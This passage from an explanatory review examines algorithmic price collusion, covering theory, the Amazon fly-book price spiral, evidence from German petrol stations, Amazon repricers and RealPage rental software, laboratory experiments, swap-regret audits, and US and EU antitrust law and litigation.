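Cho and Williams explain these episodes with large-deviations theory, which studies how quickly the probability of unlikely events shrinks and how those events come about. A fair coin has about a 3% chance of landing heads at least 60 times in 100 tosses, but only about a one in seven billion chance of landing heads at least 600 times in 1,000. Such events don't show up in averages, but they can matter if each one sets off a large change.

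The theory gives each path of the sellers' estimates a score, which is higher the more unusual the random changes needed to produce it. Of the paths that lead away from the competitive price, the one with the lowest score is by far the most likely. Any part of a path along which the sellers' own learning moves the estimates adds nothing to the score, because it needs no unusual random changes.

With the constant model, learning always pulls prices back, so each further step takes more luck. Going twice as far takes four times as much, and large changes are extremely rare. With the reaction model, the pull is weak and reverses after prices have moved a short distance. The sellers need luck only to reach that point, and their learning then moves prices most of the way to the monopoly level. This is why the episodes resemble each other and why two independent sellers appear so well coordinated.

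It also helps explain why the sellers' prices do not keep falling. If chance makes the prices seem negatively related, both sellers cut them. But the prices then move together, which raises the estimates of *b* and stops the fall.

The convergence theorem and the simulations are compatible because they weight old data differently. When every round counts equally, each new round has less influence than the last, and the episodes become rarer. They keep recurring if sellers discount old data, which is sensible when a market may change. The waiting time for an episode increases exponentially as the weight on new data shrinks, so a small change in that weight can determine whether a firm sees an episode every year or never. The episodes disappear as the number of sellers grows.

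Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers could settle at a range of high prices because they left the rival out of their demand model. The sellers here include the rival, but they mistake a coincidence for a reaction by the rival. Modelling competitors therefore helps only if the model of their behaviour is reasonably accurate.

### A book for $23.7 million

The two Amazon sellers whose prices for a book about flies reached nearly $24 million had no model of demand. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

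Eisen worked out both sellers' multipliers by watching their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and several hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Both prices therefore grew by a factor of about 1.268 a day, fast enough to take a price of $135 to $23.7 million in 51 days. Bordeebook's price rose from $3,536,675.57 to its peak of $23,698,655.93 in exactly eight rounds. The day after the peak, profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, presumably because someone had noticed how high the prices were.

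Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its better customer ratings to attract orders. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would have had to buy a copy elsewhere, so it needed a price well above profnath's.

Whether prices settle under such rules depends on how strongly the sellers react to each other. If one seller passes on a share *x* of any change in the other's price, and the other passes on a share *y*, a full round multiplies the distance from the resting price by *x* × *y*. Two sellers in the duopoly who always best respond each pass on 20%, so 4% of the distance remains after a round. If each passes on 90%, 81% remains and prices settle slowly. In the book's case, *x* × *y* was above 1, so prices moved further from the resting price every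 day. If bordeebook had matched profnath's price, *x* × *y* would have been 0.9983 and the price would have halved about every 400 rounds, eventually falling below any reasonable cost. Neither program had a floor or ceiling based on the book's value.

### Learning traders and runaway asset prices

A financial market has no fixed competitive price to return to, because asset values keep changing. Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Handshake*, therefore compare the market price with a fundamental price, the price that would have resulted if the same news had arrived but trades had not moved it. Mispricing is the percentage gap between the two. They define collusion as overpricing that persists in the long run, whether or not anyone uses threats.

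The model has two participants, a market maker and a market taker. The market maker stands ready to trade and decides how strongly purchases and sales move the price. The market taker decides how much to buy or sell. Each wants to increase its wealth, measured as cash plus the market value of its holdings.

Suppose the taker and the maker each hold 50 shares priced at 100. The taker buys one share from the maker, who lets the purchase raise the price to 101. The taker has paid 101 in cash and holds 51 shares worth 101 each, while the maker has received 101 in cash and holds 49 shares, so each one's wealth has risen by 50. If the taker then sells the share back and the maker keeps the price at 101, both have their original number of shares and are 50 richer on paper. They can keep repeating this, and 70 rises of 1% double the price.

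Foscari and colleagues prove that simple learning programs find this scheme. Each program repeatedly adjusts its settings in the direction that increases its own expected wealth. Over time, purchases move the price more and sales move it less, until the price drifts upwards relative to the fundamental price. With probability 1, the programs reach this point in finite time and never leave it. The mispricing then grows without limit, much like the price of the book about flies. In an example with fixed strategies, each purchase raises the price by 25% and each sale lowers it by 25%. If 70% of trades are purchases, the ratio of the market price to the fundamental price typically grows by about 7% per round.

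The incentive disappears if the two participants' holdings add up to zero, as with futures and options, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The paper also includes bond markets in this group, but when traders own bonds, their combined holdings are positive, so under the model they would benefit from a higher price.

Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and do not predict that real prices will rise without limit. The model leaves out other traders who could sell at the inflated price, and it rules out short selling, the usual way to bet against an overpriced asset. It also assumes that the market maker always owns some of the asset, but many real market makers try to keep their holdings close to zero and so would have little reason to want a higher price.

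Collusion can also mean that traders earn more than they would under competition. Foscari and colleagues cite simulations by Dou and colleagues (2025) in which AI speculators did so without any agreement. The mispricing then takes a different form, because prices reflect less of what traders know. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at 100 is worth 110, each share they buy raises the price by 1, and both pay the final price. In the Nash equilibrium, each buys 3.33 shares, the price rises to 106.67 and each earns 11.1. If each buys only 2.5 shares, the price rises to 105 and each earns 12.5. The price then closes half the gap to the share's true value instead of two thirds. If they knew the share was worth only 90, the same restraint in selling would leave it overpriced at 95, compared with 93.33 under competition.

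## Evidence from laboratories and real markets

Researchers studying a real market usually don't know which programs the sellers use, what each sale costs the sellers or what the competitive price is, all of which they know in a simulation. According to *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2022), field evidence is lacking partly because firms rarely disclose their pricing technology. The best evidence so far comes from German petrol stations, Amazon sellers and American landlords.

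### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change immediately to a government office, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. This creates a detailed record for researchers and makes it easy for pricing software to track rivals' prices. According to trade publications, pricing software that learns from data became widely available to stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) measured how this software affected stations' margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

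No public record shows which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly began to set prices differently. Two of the researchers describe the method in a summary article in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team tracked how often each station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week with the sharpest break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most breaks came in the summer of 2017.

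Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect margins. A good manager, for example, may both buy software and set better prices. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office can subsidise software for reasons unrelated to any particular station. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

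The effect depended on competition. In the 2021 version of the study, Assad and colleagues found no significant change at stations that had no competitor in their postcode. In postcodes with two stations, margins did not change if only one station adopted, but rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, if both did. Clark and Ershov report a rise of almost 40% in markets with two or three stations where all had adopted. The 28% figure that Bichler and colleagues cite matches the 2020 version of the study by Assad, Clark and colleagues.

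If the software mainly improved demand forecasts, it should also have helped stations without competitors. The lack of an effect there is good but not conclusive evidence against that explanation, because software that predicts rivals' prices is useful only to a station that has rivals. The lack of an effect also makes it less likely that the adopting brands had decided to raise margins everywhere.

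Margins began to rise only about a year after all stations in a market had adopted pricing programs, which Assad and colleagues interpret as a sign that the programs were learning not to compete. But most stations adopted them in mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018, so in most markets the data cover only about half a year of the rise. Frick notes that these stations change prices about once an hour. At that rate, a year has fewer than 9,000 periods, about 1% of what Q-learning typically needed in simulations. Commercial programs may learn faster, and they train on past data before they set any prices. Frick also points out that the German timescale is similar to the one Byrne and de Roos found for human collusion, so it may have been the managers, rather than the programs, who learned not to compete.

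When both stations in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each was more likely to answer a price cut immediately with a cut of its own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The method partly explains this finding, since a faster response to rivals was one of the signs used to identify adopters, but it doesn't explain why the change appeared only for cuts. That difference fits a punishment scheme better than a program that follows its rival in both directions. However, a simple promise to match lower prices would produce the same pattern, and Shell had introduced such a policy in 2015.

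The main alternative explanation is that competing stations bought the same software. A common supplier could coordinate their prices without the software learning to punish rivals. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that the data do not show which software each station used.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff studies much simpler programs, the repricing tools that Amazon sellers often use to undercut the cheapest competitor by a small amount. The data show when a seller started using one, so Musolff did not have to infer adoption from prices.

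An event study, which compares prices before and after a change, suggests that sellers who adopt a repricing tool lower their prices by 16.93% and that market prices fall by 9.67%. This kind of automation therefore strengthened competition at first.

Software companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. Suppose one seller's program always charges a cent less than the cheapest competitor. If that competitor resets its price from $20 to $25, the program raises its own price from $19.99 to $24.99. Then the undercutting starts again. Musolff finds that when a seller adopts resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and the market price both eventually rise by 11.4%.

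If both effects applied to the same product, a market price of $100 would first fall to $90.33 and then rise to about $100.60. This comparison is rough because the estimates come from different sets of products, but it suggests that resetting can cancel the initial benefit to buyers. Musolff's model predicts that the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price, but cycles were still relatively rare in the data, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

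These price rises work because the rival has committed to a rule that follows prices up as well as down, much like the programs that Brown and MacKay studied. They require neither learning nor punishment. The effect is hard to measure mainly because sellers choose when to adopt a repricing tool. A seller who expects a price war may start using one just before prices would have fallen anyway.

Amazon earns commissions from other sellers while competing with them. Eisfeld, Yan and Yu (2026), in *Pricing Patterns on Dual-Mode E-Commerce Platforms*, show in a preliminary model that this dual role changes price competition. Some price patterns on Amazon may therefore result more from Amazon's dual role than from the sellers' software.

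Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, find that algorithm use is associated with lower prices when consumers need more effort to compare products. They suggest that the sellers' algorithms learn to bid less for advertising, which lowers costs and lets sellers charge less. If so, coordination between algorithms would help buyers, at least in some markets.

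### Rental software in the United States

Many American landlords use software that recommends a rent for each apartment. Tenants and governments have sued the largest supplier, RealPage, over this software. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, examined rents and occupancy in the 50 largest metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. They identified users by hand from archived industry surveys, press releases and social media. Unlike the researchers in Germany, they usually knew which program a building used. By 2019, about 25% of the buildings in their data used pricing software.

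Calder-Wang and Kim first compared users of the pricing software with non-users in the same city and price range. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, users charged lower rents and filled more apartments. During the recovery, they charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Coordination alone would have kept users' rents higher in both periods, so the software evidently helped landlords respond to demand. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that non-users' markups over cost were 49% above the most profitable level in 2009–2011 and 29% below it in 2016–2019. A landlord who adopted the software in the later period could therefore have raised rents considerably without coordinating with anyone.

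In neighbourhoods where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more vacancies. Strong local demand would explain the higher rents but not the vacancies. Nearby use of a competing program had no significant effect. This pattern suggests coordination through a common program, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could also produce it.

To separate coordination from costs, Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test on data from ten cities:

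1. They estimated how renters respond to rents. A 1% increase at one building reduces its demand by about 3.3%, while a 1% increase at all buildings in the data reduces their total demand by only 1.3%.
2. They calculated the markup each landlord would choose when maximising its own profit, and the markup it would choose when users of the same program maximised their joint profit.
3. They subtracted each markup from the actual rent to get the cost it implied.
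4. They checked which set of costs behaved more like real costs. A building's unexplained costs should not depend on how many similar buildings compete with it, for example, although its markup should.

For 2009–2017, the test favoured joint profit maximisation among users of each of the two main programs, RealPage's YieldStar and its rival LRO, with test statistics of 2.93 and 2.67 (anything above 1.96 is significant). There was no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups.

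The estimated effect was about $25 per apartment per month in 2019. This is the difference between the markups in the two models, not an observed rent increase. Calder-Wang and Kim put the national total at $1.5 billion a year, but $24.90 a month for 4.2 million apartments comes to about $1.25 billion. The estimate leaves out any response by landlords who don't use the software, who would probably raise their rents too.

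The effect is fairly small partly because 79% of renters who leave a building in the data move to rental housing that the data doesn't cover, so competing landlords in the data gain few of them. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol give another reason in work that PYMNTS describes. When most apartments are full, a landlord has little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor, so the two landlords gain less from coordinating.

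RealPage's purchase of LRO in December 2017 might have provided a better test. If a common owner coordinated all users, rents should have risen most where the two programs had split the market. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant change in rents or occupancy. They attribute this to the company keeping the programs separate, and they have good evidence that it did, but they acknowledge that the result would also fit a market without coordination. The conduct test for full coordination under the merged company is not significant either.

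The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) also estimates the harm, but it is not independent confirmation because its technical appendix (Council of Economic Advisers, 2024) took its measures of renters' price sensitivity from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. That version put the responses to a 1% rent increase at 4.8% for one building and 1.9% for all buildings, well above the 2026 figures.

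### People and algorithms in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can decide who uses an algorithm. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, recruited 309 participants and put them in three-firm markets. In each round, every firm charged 100 or 60, and the cheapest firms shared all the customers. Each firm earned 800 if all three charged 100 and 480 if all three charged 60, but a firm that undercut the other two earned 1,440. Participants played three games of at least 20 rounds, with new competitors in each game.

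In half of the sessions, an algorithm made the decisions for one firm, and a participant who did nothing received the profit. The algorithm used a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying an opponent's last move. It charged 100 in the first round, and after that it charged 100 with a probability equal to the share of its two rivals that had done so in the previous round.

Normann and Sternberg also varied what participants knew. Some knew whether their market included an algorithm, while others knew only that there was a 50% chance of one. None of the participants knew how the algorithm worked. The table gives the share of decisions to charge 100 in rounds 6 to 19.

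| | Three people, all games | Two people and an algorithm, all games | Three people, last game | Two people and an algorithm, last game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants knew | 26% | 28% | 28% | 38% |
| Participants did not know | 19% | 34% | 22% | 51% |

The algorithm made high prices significantly more common only when participants did not know whether they faced one. Knowing had no significant effect by itself, though the averages suggest that people trusted algorithms less. When Normann and Sternberg paid participants for accurate guesses, those in all-human markets put the probability that they faced an algorithm at 58%, compared with 46% for those who did face one. Participants seem to have associated cooperation with people.

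The effect on buyers was smaller than it might appear from the table, because buyers paid 100 only if all three firms charged it. This happened 27% of the time with an algorithm and 18% without, so the average price paid was about 71 instead of 67, a difference of 5%.

The firm with the algorithm earned less than its rivals because it often charged 100 while one of them charged 60. Each firm would so prefer a competitor to adopt the algorithm first, which is a reason to doubt that such programs would spread without a common supplier or some other coordination.

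The experiment shows that a simple rule can help people keep prices high, but not that a program would learn such a rule. This limitation may matter less than it seems, because most of the pricing software on Bol.com, an online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands, consisted of a few if-then rules, according to a study by Wieting and Sapi that Normann and Sternberg cite.

The all-human markets are also a reminder that people can collude tacitly. In earlier experiments, two human sellers often colluded, while groups of four or more usually did not. Normann and Sternberg also cite four separate studies in which people played against computers. None included an all-human comparison, so they could not show whether the computers made any difference.

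### Why high prices do not reveal their cause

Suppose both sellers in the duopoly charge 1.786, 14% above the competitive price of 1.5625. At least five explanations fit these prices. They differ in what the rival would do if one seller cut its price for one round to 1.607, its best response.

| Explanation | Why both charge 1.786 | Rival's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Learned punishment | Each program has learned that a price cut starts a price war | About 1.563, at least for a while |
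| Commitment | Each program follows half of the other's price changes | 1.697 |
| Faulty learning | Each seller misjudges demand because both tried the same prices together | 1.786 |
| Shared data | One supplier uses both sellers' data to recommend the price | Depends on the supplier's rule |
| Better forecasting | Both programs noticed that demand had risen | 1.750 |

The last explanation involves no loss of competition. If the 2.5 in the demand formula has risen to 2.86, the competitive price is now 1.786. An economist who missed the change in demand would wrongly conclude that the sellers had 67% of the extra profit available from collusion.

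Shared data can also raise prices without collusion. If a supplier pools its customers' records, each customer gets a better forecast and may charge more as a result. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, are developing a method to separate this effect from collusion in rental housing. The method identifies which costs could explain the observed rents if landlords competed, whatever information they had. Rents that no plausible costs could explain would point to collusion. The preliminary draft's abstract describes the method but gives no results.

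The causes can also occur together. Normann and Sternberg mention work by Kastius and Schlosser in which one seller's program was committed to a simple rule, which punished the other seller's learning program with competitive prices until it set a high price. This forced the learning program to collude, because it learned to avoid the punishment.

Calder-Wang and Kim acknowledge that their test can favour joint profit maximisation but cannot show how landlords came to price that way. The possibilities they list are learned collusion, demand models that ignore competitors, poorly designed price experiments and an explicit instruction in the code.

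### What would tell the explanations apart

**Logged code** would quickly show whether a program uses competitors' private data and whether it maximises one customer's profit or everyone's. For a learning program, investigators would also need its data and saved copies of what it had learned at different times. The code of Q-learning, for example, contains no rule for punishment, which exists only in the table of values that the program has learned. Investigators would also need a record of the prices that people changed by hand. Landlords reportedly accept 80 to 90% of RealPage's recommendations, so the rest could matter.

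Forcing one seller to deviate from its usual price shows how its rival reacts. In the duopoly, a one-round cut from 1.786 to 1.607 raises the seller's profit in that round by about 1.3% under the first four explanations. If better forecasting is the cause, the same cut lowers profit by 1%, even if the rival does nothing. Noise in a single day's sales would hide differences this small, so a real test would need many cuts at random times. Some would have to last weeks, because a slow learner barely reacts to one round. Each seller would also have to take a turn making the cuts.

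**Staggered adoption** of pricing software can show whether it raises prices, especially if sellers receive it in random order. Ideally, some markets would have no users, some one user, some two users of the same program and some two users of different programs. If prices rose only where both users had the same program, the likely cause would be a common supplier or identical learning errors. If prices also rose where the programs differed, it would be more plausible that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. The speed of the increase would also help distinguish a fixed rule, which affects prices almost at once, from learning, which takes longer.

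Harrington (2024) proposes a related test for whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt a supplier's algorithm. The average price that adopters charge should rise with the number of adopters if they coordinated, but not if they decided independently. German margins did rise with the number of adopters, but two programs that had learned to punish price cuts would produce the same result without coordinated adoption. The test is therefore more informative when investigators already know that the algorithm doesn't learn to punish price cuts.

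The German data record every price change but do not identify the pricing software. The American data usually identify the software but contain only one rent a year for each type of apartment, too few to show how landlords react to each other. A software supplier's own records would contain both the price changes and the software used.

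## Auditing and regulating pricing algorithms

Investigators rarely have the evidence to explain why prices are high, such as logged code, forced price cuts or staggered adoption. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose a test that doesn't require that explanation. It measures a seller's swap regret, which is how much more the seller could have earned by replacing one of its usual prices with another. A seller with low swap regret is close to best responding to its market, and they argue that best responding is not collusion. A regulator could therefore require every pricing algorithm to pass the test.

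### The audit step by step

In each round, the seller logs the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability its program assigned to each possible price. The auditor does not need the source code, a model of demand or data from rivals. The test assumes that a higher price never increases the quantity sold and that the seller's unit cost stays the same.

Suppose a seller in the duopoly charges the monopoly price of 2.083 with probability 0.9 and 1.667 with probability 0.1, while its rival always charges 2.083. The audit has four steps:

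1. **Estimate what each price would have sold.** The seller sells 1.667 units when it charges 1.667. This happens in one round out of ten, so the auditor records 16.67 for those rounds and zero for the rest, which averages 1.667. The same method gives 1.25 units at a price of 2.083.
2. **Find the best replacement for each price.** If costs are zero, 2.083 earns 2.604 and 1.667 earns 2.778. Replacing the higher price would have gained 0.174 in 90% of rounds, so the swap regret is 0.156 per round.
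3. **Repeat this for every plausible cost** and keep the lowest result.
4. **Add a margin of error** and compare the total with twice a target level.

With enough data and enough price trials, a seller whose regret is below the target will very probably pass. One whose regret is more than twice the target at every plausible cost will very probably fail.

The audit helps to sort the possible explanations for a price of 1.786. Two sellers have a regret of about 0.032 per round if they charge this price because they fear punishment, follow each other's prices, misjudge demand or let a supplier maximise their joint profit. If demand has risen and 1.786 is now the competitive price, their regret is zero and they pass the audit. They also pass if a supplier pools their data but each seller charges its own best response.

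This standard allows prices to move together. Hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays, because they all know demand is higher then. Ordinary regret would be too weak a test. In one of Hartline and colleagues' examples, a seller recognises customers who are unwilling to pay much and charges them 0.30, while charging everyone else the collusive price of 0.66. No single price would have earned more, so the seller has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have swap regret.

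The original test required the seller to charge every possible price with some probability in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. If a seller never charges some price, the auditor assumes the worst case for the seller, which is that it would have sold as much at that price as at the next lower price it did charge. A seller that always charges the competitive price of 1.5625 would then appear able to sell just as much at 2.083, and so to be losing 0.81 per round. To pass, it has to try higher prices occasionally and show that it loses customers at those prices.

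### How much data it takes

Suppose there are ten prices, the highest is 1, and the seller charges each with a probability of at least 1%. Under the published formula, testing for a regret of 0.01 with 95% confidence then takes about 170 billion rounds. Trying every price this often could also add as much as 0.10 to the seller's regret, ten times the target. Trying them rarely enough to keep the added regret within 0.01 would raise the requirement to about 17 trillion rounds.

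The test needs about 146,000 rounds in a much easier case, with two prices, each charged half the time, and a target of 0.05. That is almost three years if prices change every ten minutes. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the test suits online markets with very frequent transactions, and they leave a more efficient version to future work.

These are worst-case guarantees, and the estimates can be useful much sooner. In the paper's simulations, two Q-learning programs without memory competed for a million rounds and mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive equilibrium. The auditor's estimate of the first seller's regret at its true cost was about 0.012, above an illustrative threshold of 0.006. But the programs charged each of their less favoured prices only about once in 1,900 rounds, so the formula would have given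 a margin of error of around 150, far more than any seller's possible regret. Under the full test, even a perfectly competitive seller that tried other prices this rarely would have failed.

### Unknown costs

The first seller's true cost in the simulation was 0.10. When the auditor assumed a cost of 0.30, the estimated regret fell to 0.003 and the seller passed, because a high price looks competitive to an auditor who believes that costs are high.

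The same problem arises in the duopoly. The monopoly price of 2.083 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 0.833, and 1.786 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 0.357. An auditor who could not rule out costs of 40% of the price would therefore have to pass two sellers charging the monopoly price.

Hartline and colleagues suggest that a regulator investigate which costs are reasonable in the industry, and that suppliers of pricing software record the costs their customers enter. The recorded costs may still be false, because sellers can gain by overstating their costs to their own software. The assumption of a constant cost also fits petrol poorly, because its wholesale price keeps changing, although an auditor could at least observe that price.

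The audit can also fail sellers who do no harm. A shop that charges 1.40 in the duopoly to attract new customers, while its rival charges 1.5625, has a regret of 0.026 per round, not much less than that of the two sellers who charge 1.786. Sellers have ordinary reasons to give up profit today, such as building a customer base, which Hartline and colleagues overlook when they consider it unlikely that a profit-seeking seller would have a good reason to use an algorithm that doesn't optimise. An auditor could avoid penalising low prices by counting only the gains from price cuts, but a seller that raises its price to save scarce stock would still look uncompetitive.

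### One compliant seller is not enough

A seller can pass the audit and still charge high prices if its rival does not comply. The learner does this in the equilibrium without threats. Hartline and colleagues reply that the rival, an optimiser, would fail the audit. If every seller passes with low enough regret, the record of play is close to a correlated equilibrium, which in the duopoly means competitive prices. The reply is sound, but it requires the audit to cover every seller in the market. A voluntary certificate for individual sellers would protect buyers much less, and a rule that covered only algorithms would miss an optimiser who sets prices by hand.

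The economists Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner propose building the correction into the software. A seller could use any pricing program but would have to enclose it in a "pricing wrapper", a second program that keeps regret low. The wrapper follows the first program's recommendations as long as they do well. If the program keeps recommending 2.083 when 1.667 would earn more, the wrapper starts charging 1.667. A threat to punish price cuts no longer works, because the wrapper responds only to current profit. Like the audit, the wrapper needs many price trials to estimate what other prices would earn.

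Chassang had already used a related idea to look for uncompetitive bidding in procurement auctions. Investigators can see every firm's bids and use the auction rules to work out who would have won with a different bid, so they need far less experimentation than they would in a shop. The method also allows costs to change between auctions. Procurement may therefore be a more practical place to start auditing than retail.

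### Why US law looks for an agreement

No US court treats high swap regret as an offence. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against price fixing, requires an agreement between competitors, so firms that merely watch each other and keep prices high do not break it. In 1988, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, asked how a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". Courts look for additional evidence that firms did not act independently before inferring an agreement from similar prices.

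Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that this tolerance rests on two practical problems that algorithms remove. Courts could not tell collusion from an independent response to the same market, but they can inspect and test a program. They also had no good remedy short of setting prices themselves, but they can tell a firm to stop using a particular kind of program. Sethi would therefore treat the use of a collusive algorithm as a tacit agreement and proposes a different test for each of three situations:

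- If a programmer wrote the collusive rule, experts would look for it in the code.
- If a program may have learned to collude, they would run it in a simulated market and see whether it develops a reward-punishment scheme.
- If competitors use the same supplier, they would check whether average prices rise with the number of users.

Sethi's simulation test is most convincing for rules that somebody wrote. It is less reliable for programs that learn, because what they learn depends on demand, on their rivals and even on the wording of a prompt. Hartline and colleagues also point to Volkswagen, whose cars behaved differently during emissions tests. Programs that charge high prices by mistake would pass the simulation test, because they don't punish rivals, but they would fail a swap-regret audit.

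Courts have so far been reluctant to take this approach. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to raise prices where it expected other retailers to follow. A judge let the claim proceed in 2024 under the separate FTC Act but, as Sethi describes it, treated the practice as one firm's conduct, which is unlawful only with evidence of anticompetitive intent. Courts have not yet ruled on programs that learn on their own to collude, and most scholars expect the agreement requirement to protect them.

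### Shared software in court

Antitrust law applies more easily to competitors who use the same pricing supplier, though appeals courts have reached different results. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled against hotel customers who had sued over a shared pricing service. Sethi reads the decision as treating competitors' subscriptions to the same service as only parallel conduct. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

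In July 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the complaint alleges that the hotels shared their current private prices and occupancy figures with a common platform, knowing their competitors did the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. The court held that these allegations, if true, could amount to an agreement. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, noted that a criminal case would require proof beyond reasonable doubt. He also stressed that competitors can agree to fix a price even if they do not always stick to it, so occasionally overriding the software may be no defence.

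The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024, alleging that its software let landlords share confidential information and align their rents. The settlement the department announced in November 2025 would stop RealPage from using competitors' current private data to recommend rents, though it could still train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old. These terms limit information sharing but do not require the software to maximise each landlord's profit separately.

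Other RealPage cases have continued. RealPage argued that its federal settlement had made the states' claims moot (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the third quarter of 2026, a federal court let a bipartisan group of state attorneys general pursue claims against RealPage and three landlords, and the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord, according to Morrison Foerster. LivCor, a landlord owned by Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states $7 million (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). The District of Columbia has settled with several landlords, but its case against RealPage and others remains open. A judge has cancelled that case's trial date of 29 March 2027 (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

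The largest payment, nearly $360 million, goes to renters. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the settlement of their class action. The payment equals about three and a half months of the nationwide rent effect that Calder-Wang and Kim's figures imply. The cases have produced substantial payments but no judgment on whether landlords who used the software had an agreement, since a settlement does not establish that anyone broke the law.

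A June 2026 lawsuit in California concerns fuel-pricing software from Kalibrate. If the case reaches the exchange of evidence, it could provide a record of which stations used the same software and how it set their prices, which the German petrol data lack.

### New state laws and European law

California and New York passed laws in 2025 that focus on shared software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one used by two or more people that relies on competitor data to influence prices. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends. The law also makes it easier to start a case, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

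New York's law, Senate Bill S7882, applies only to rental housing. It targets software that collects data from several landlords, analyses it and recommends rents or other lease terms. Landlords who set rents with such software can be liable if they act knowingly or recklessly, and so can the companies that supply it.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe both laws as complete bans on algorithms. This overstates the laws, which still let a seller use its own program to learn from its own sales. The laws also leave a gap. Two California sellers who use the same UCB program without any competitor data could reach high prices by trying the same prices at the same time, and the software would not count as a common pricing algorithm.

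European Union law has a similar gap but a different way to close it. Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and "concerted practices", which require some contact or mutual understanding. Article 102 forbids the abuse of a dominant position by "one or more" firms, so it can apply to several firms that are dominant together. Since the 2002 *Airtours* judgment, EU courts have generally looked for three conditions: the firms can monitor each other, they can punish departures from the common policy, and neither customers nor outside competitors can undermine it.

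These conditions describe a learned reward-punishment scheme quite well, but they are a poor fit for high prices caused by faulty learning, where nothing deters a price cut. Collective dominance is also not illegal in itself, so an authority would have to show an abuse, such as excessive prices, and to do that it would have to estimate the competitive price. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 102, dated September 2026, began as a 2024 draft on conduct that excludes competitors, which is a different kind of abuse from harming customers through high prices.

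### Restricting algorithms or their data

The argument for restrictions is that lawsuits come late and depend on evidence that may not exist. A rule about data is easier to check than a theory about what a program has learned. For example, if a supplier may not use one landlord's private data to recommend prices to another, an inspector can check the program's inputs. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds in simulations that when sellers update prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on which inputs their programs can use to set prices.

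Hartline and colleagues object that a ban on all exchange of information between algorithms would ban effective learning. They prove that, in some games, programs without swap regret necessarily reveal valuable information through their actions. In the example behind the proof, a learner has three actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–500 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Rounds 501–1,000 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

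No fixed action earns more than 0 in total. A learner without swap regret has to play action 1 in the first half and switch to action 2 no later than 250 rounds into the second half, so it earns at least 250. Its switch shows it has learned something about the game. When the other player is also a learner, each can use information from the other's actions.

This is a good argument against requiring programs to ignore each other's behaviour in the market, but a weak one against limiting the use of private data, since a program can learn from its own sales without seeing its competitors' leases. Hartline and colleagues themselves recommend closer scrutiny of shared suppliers and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

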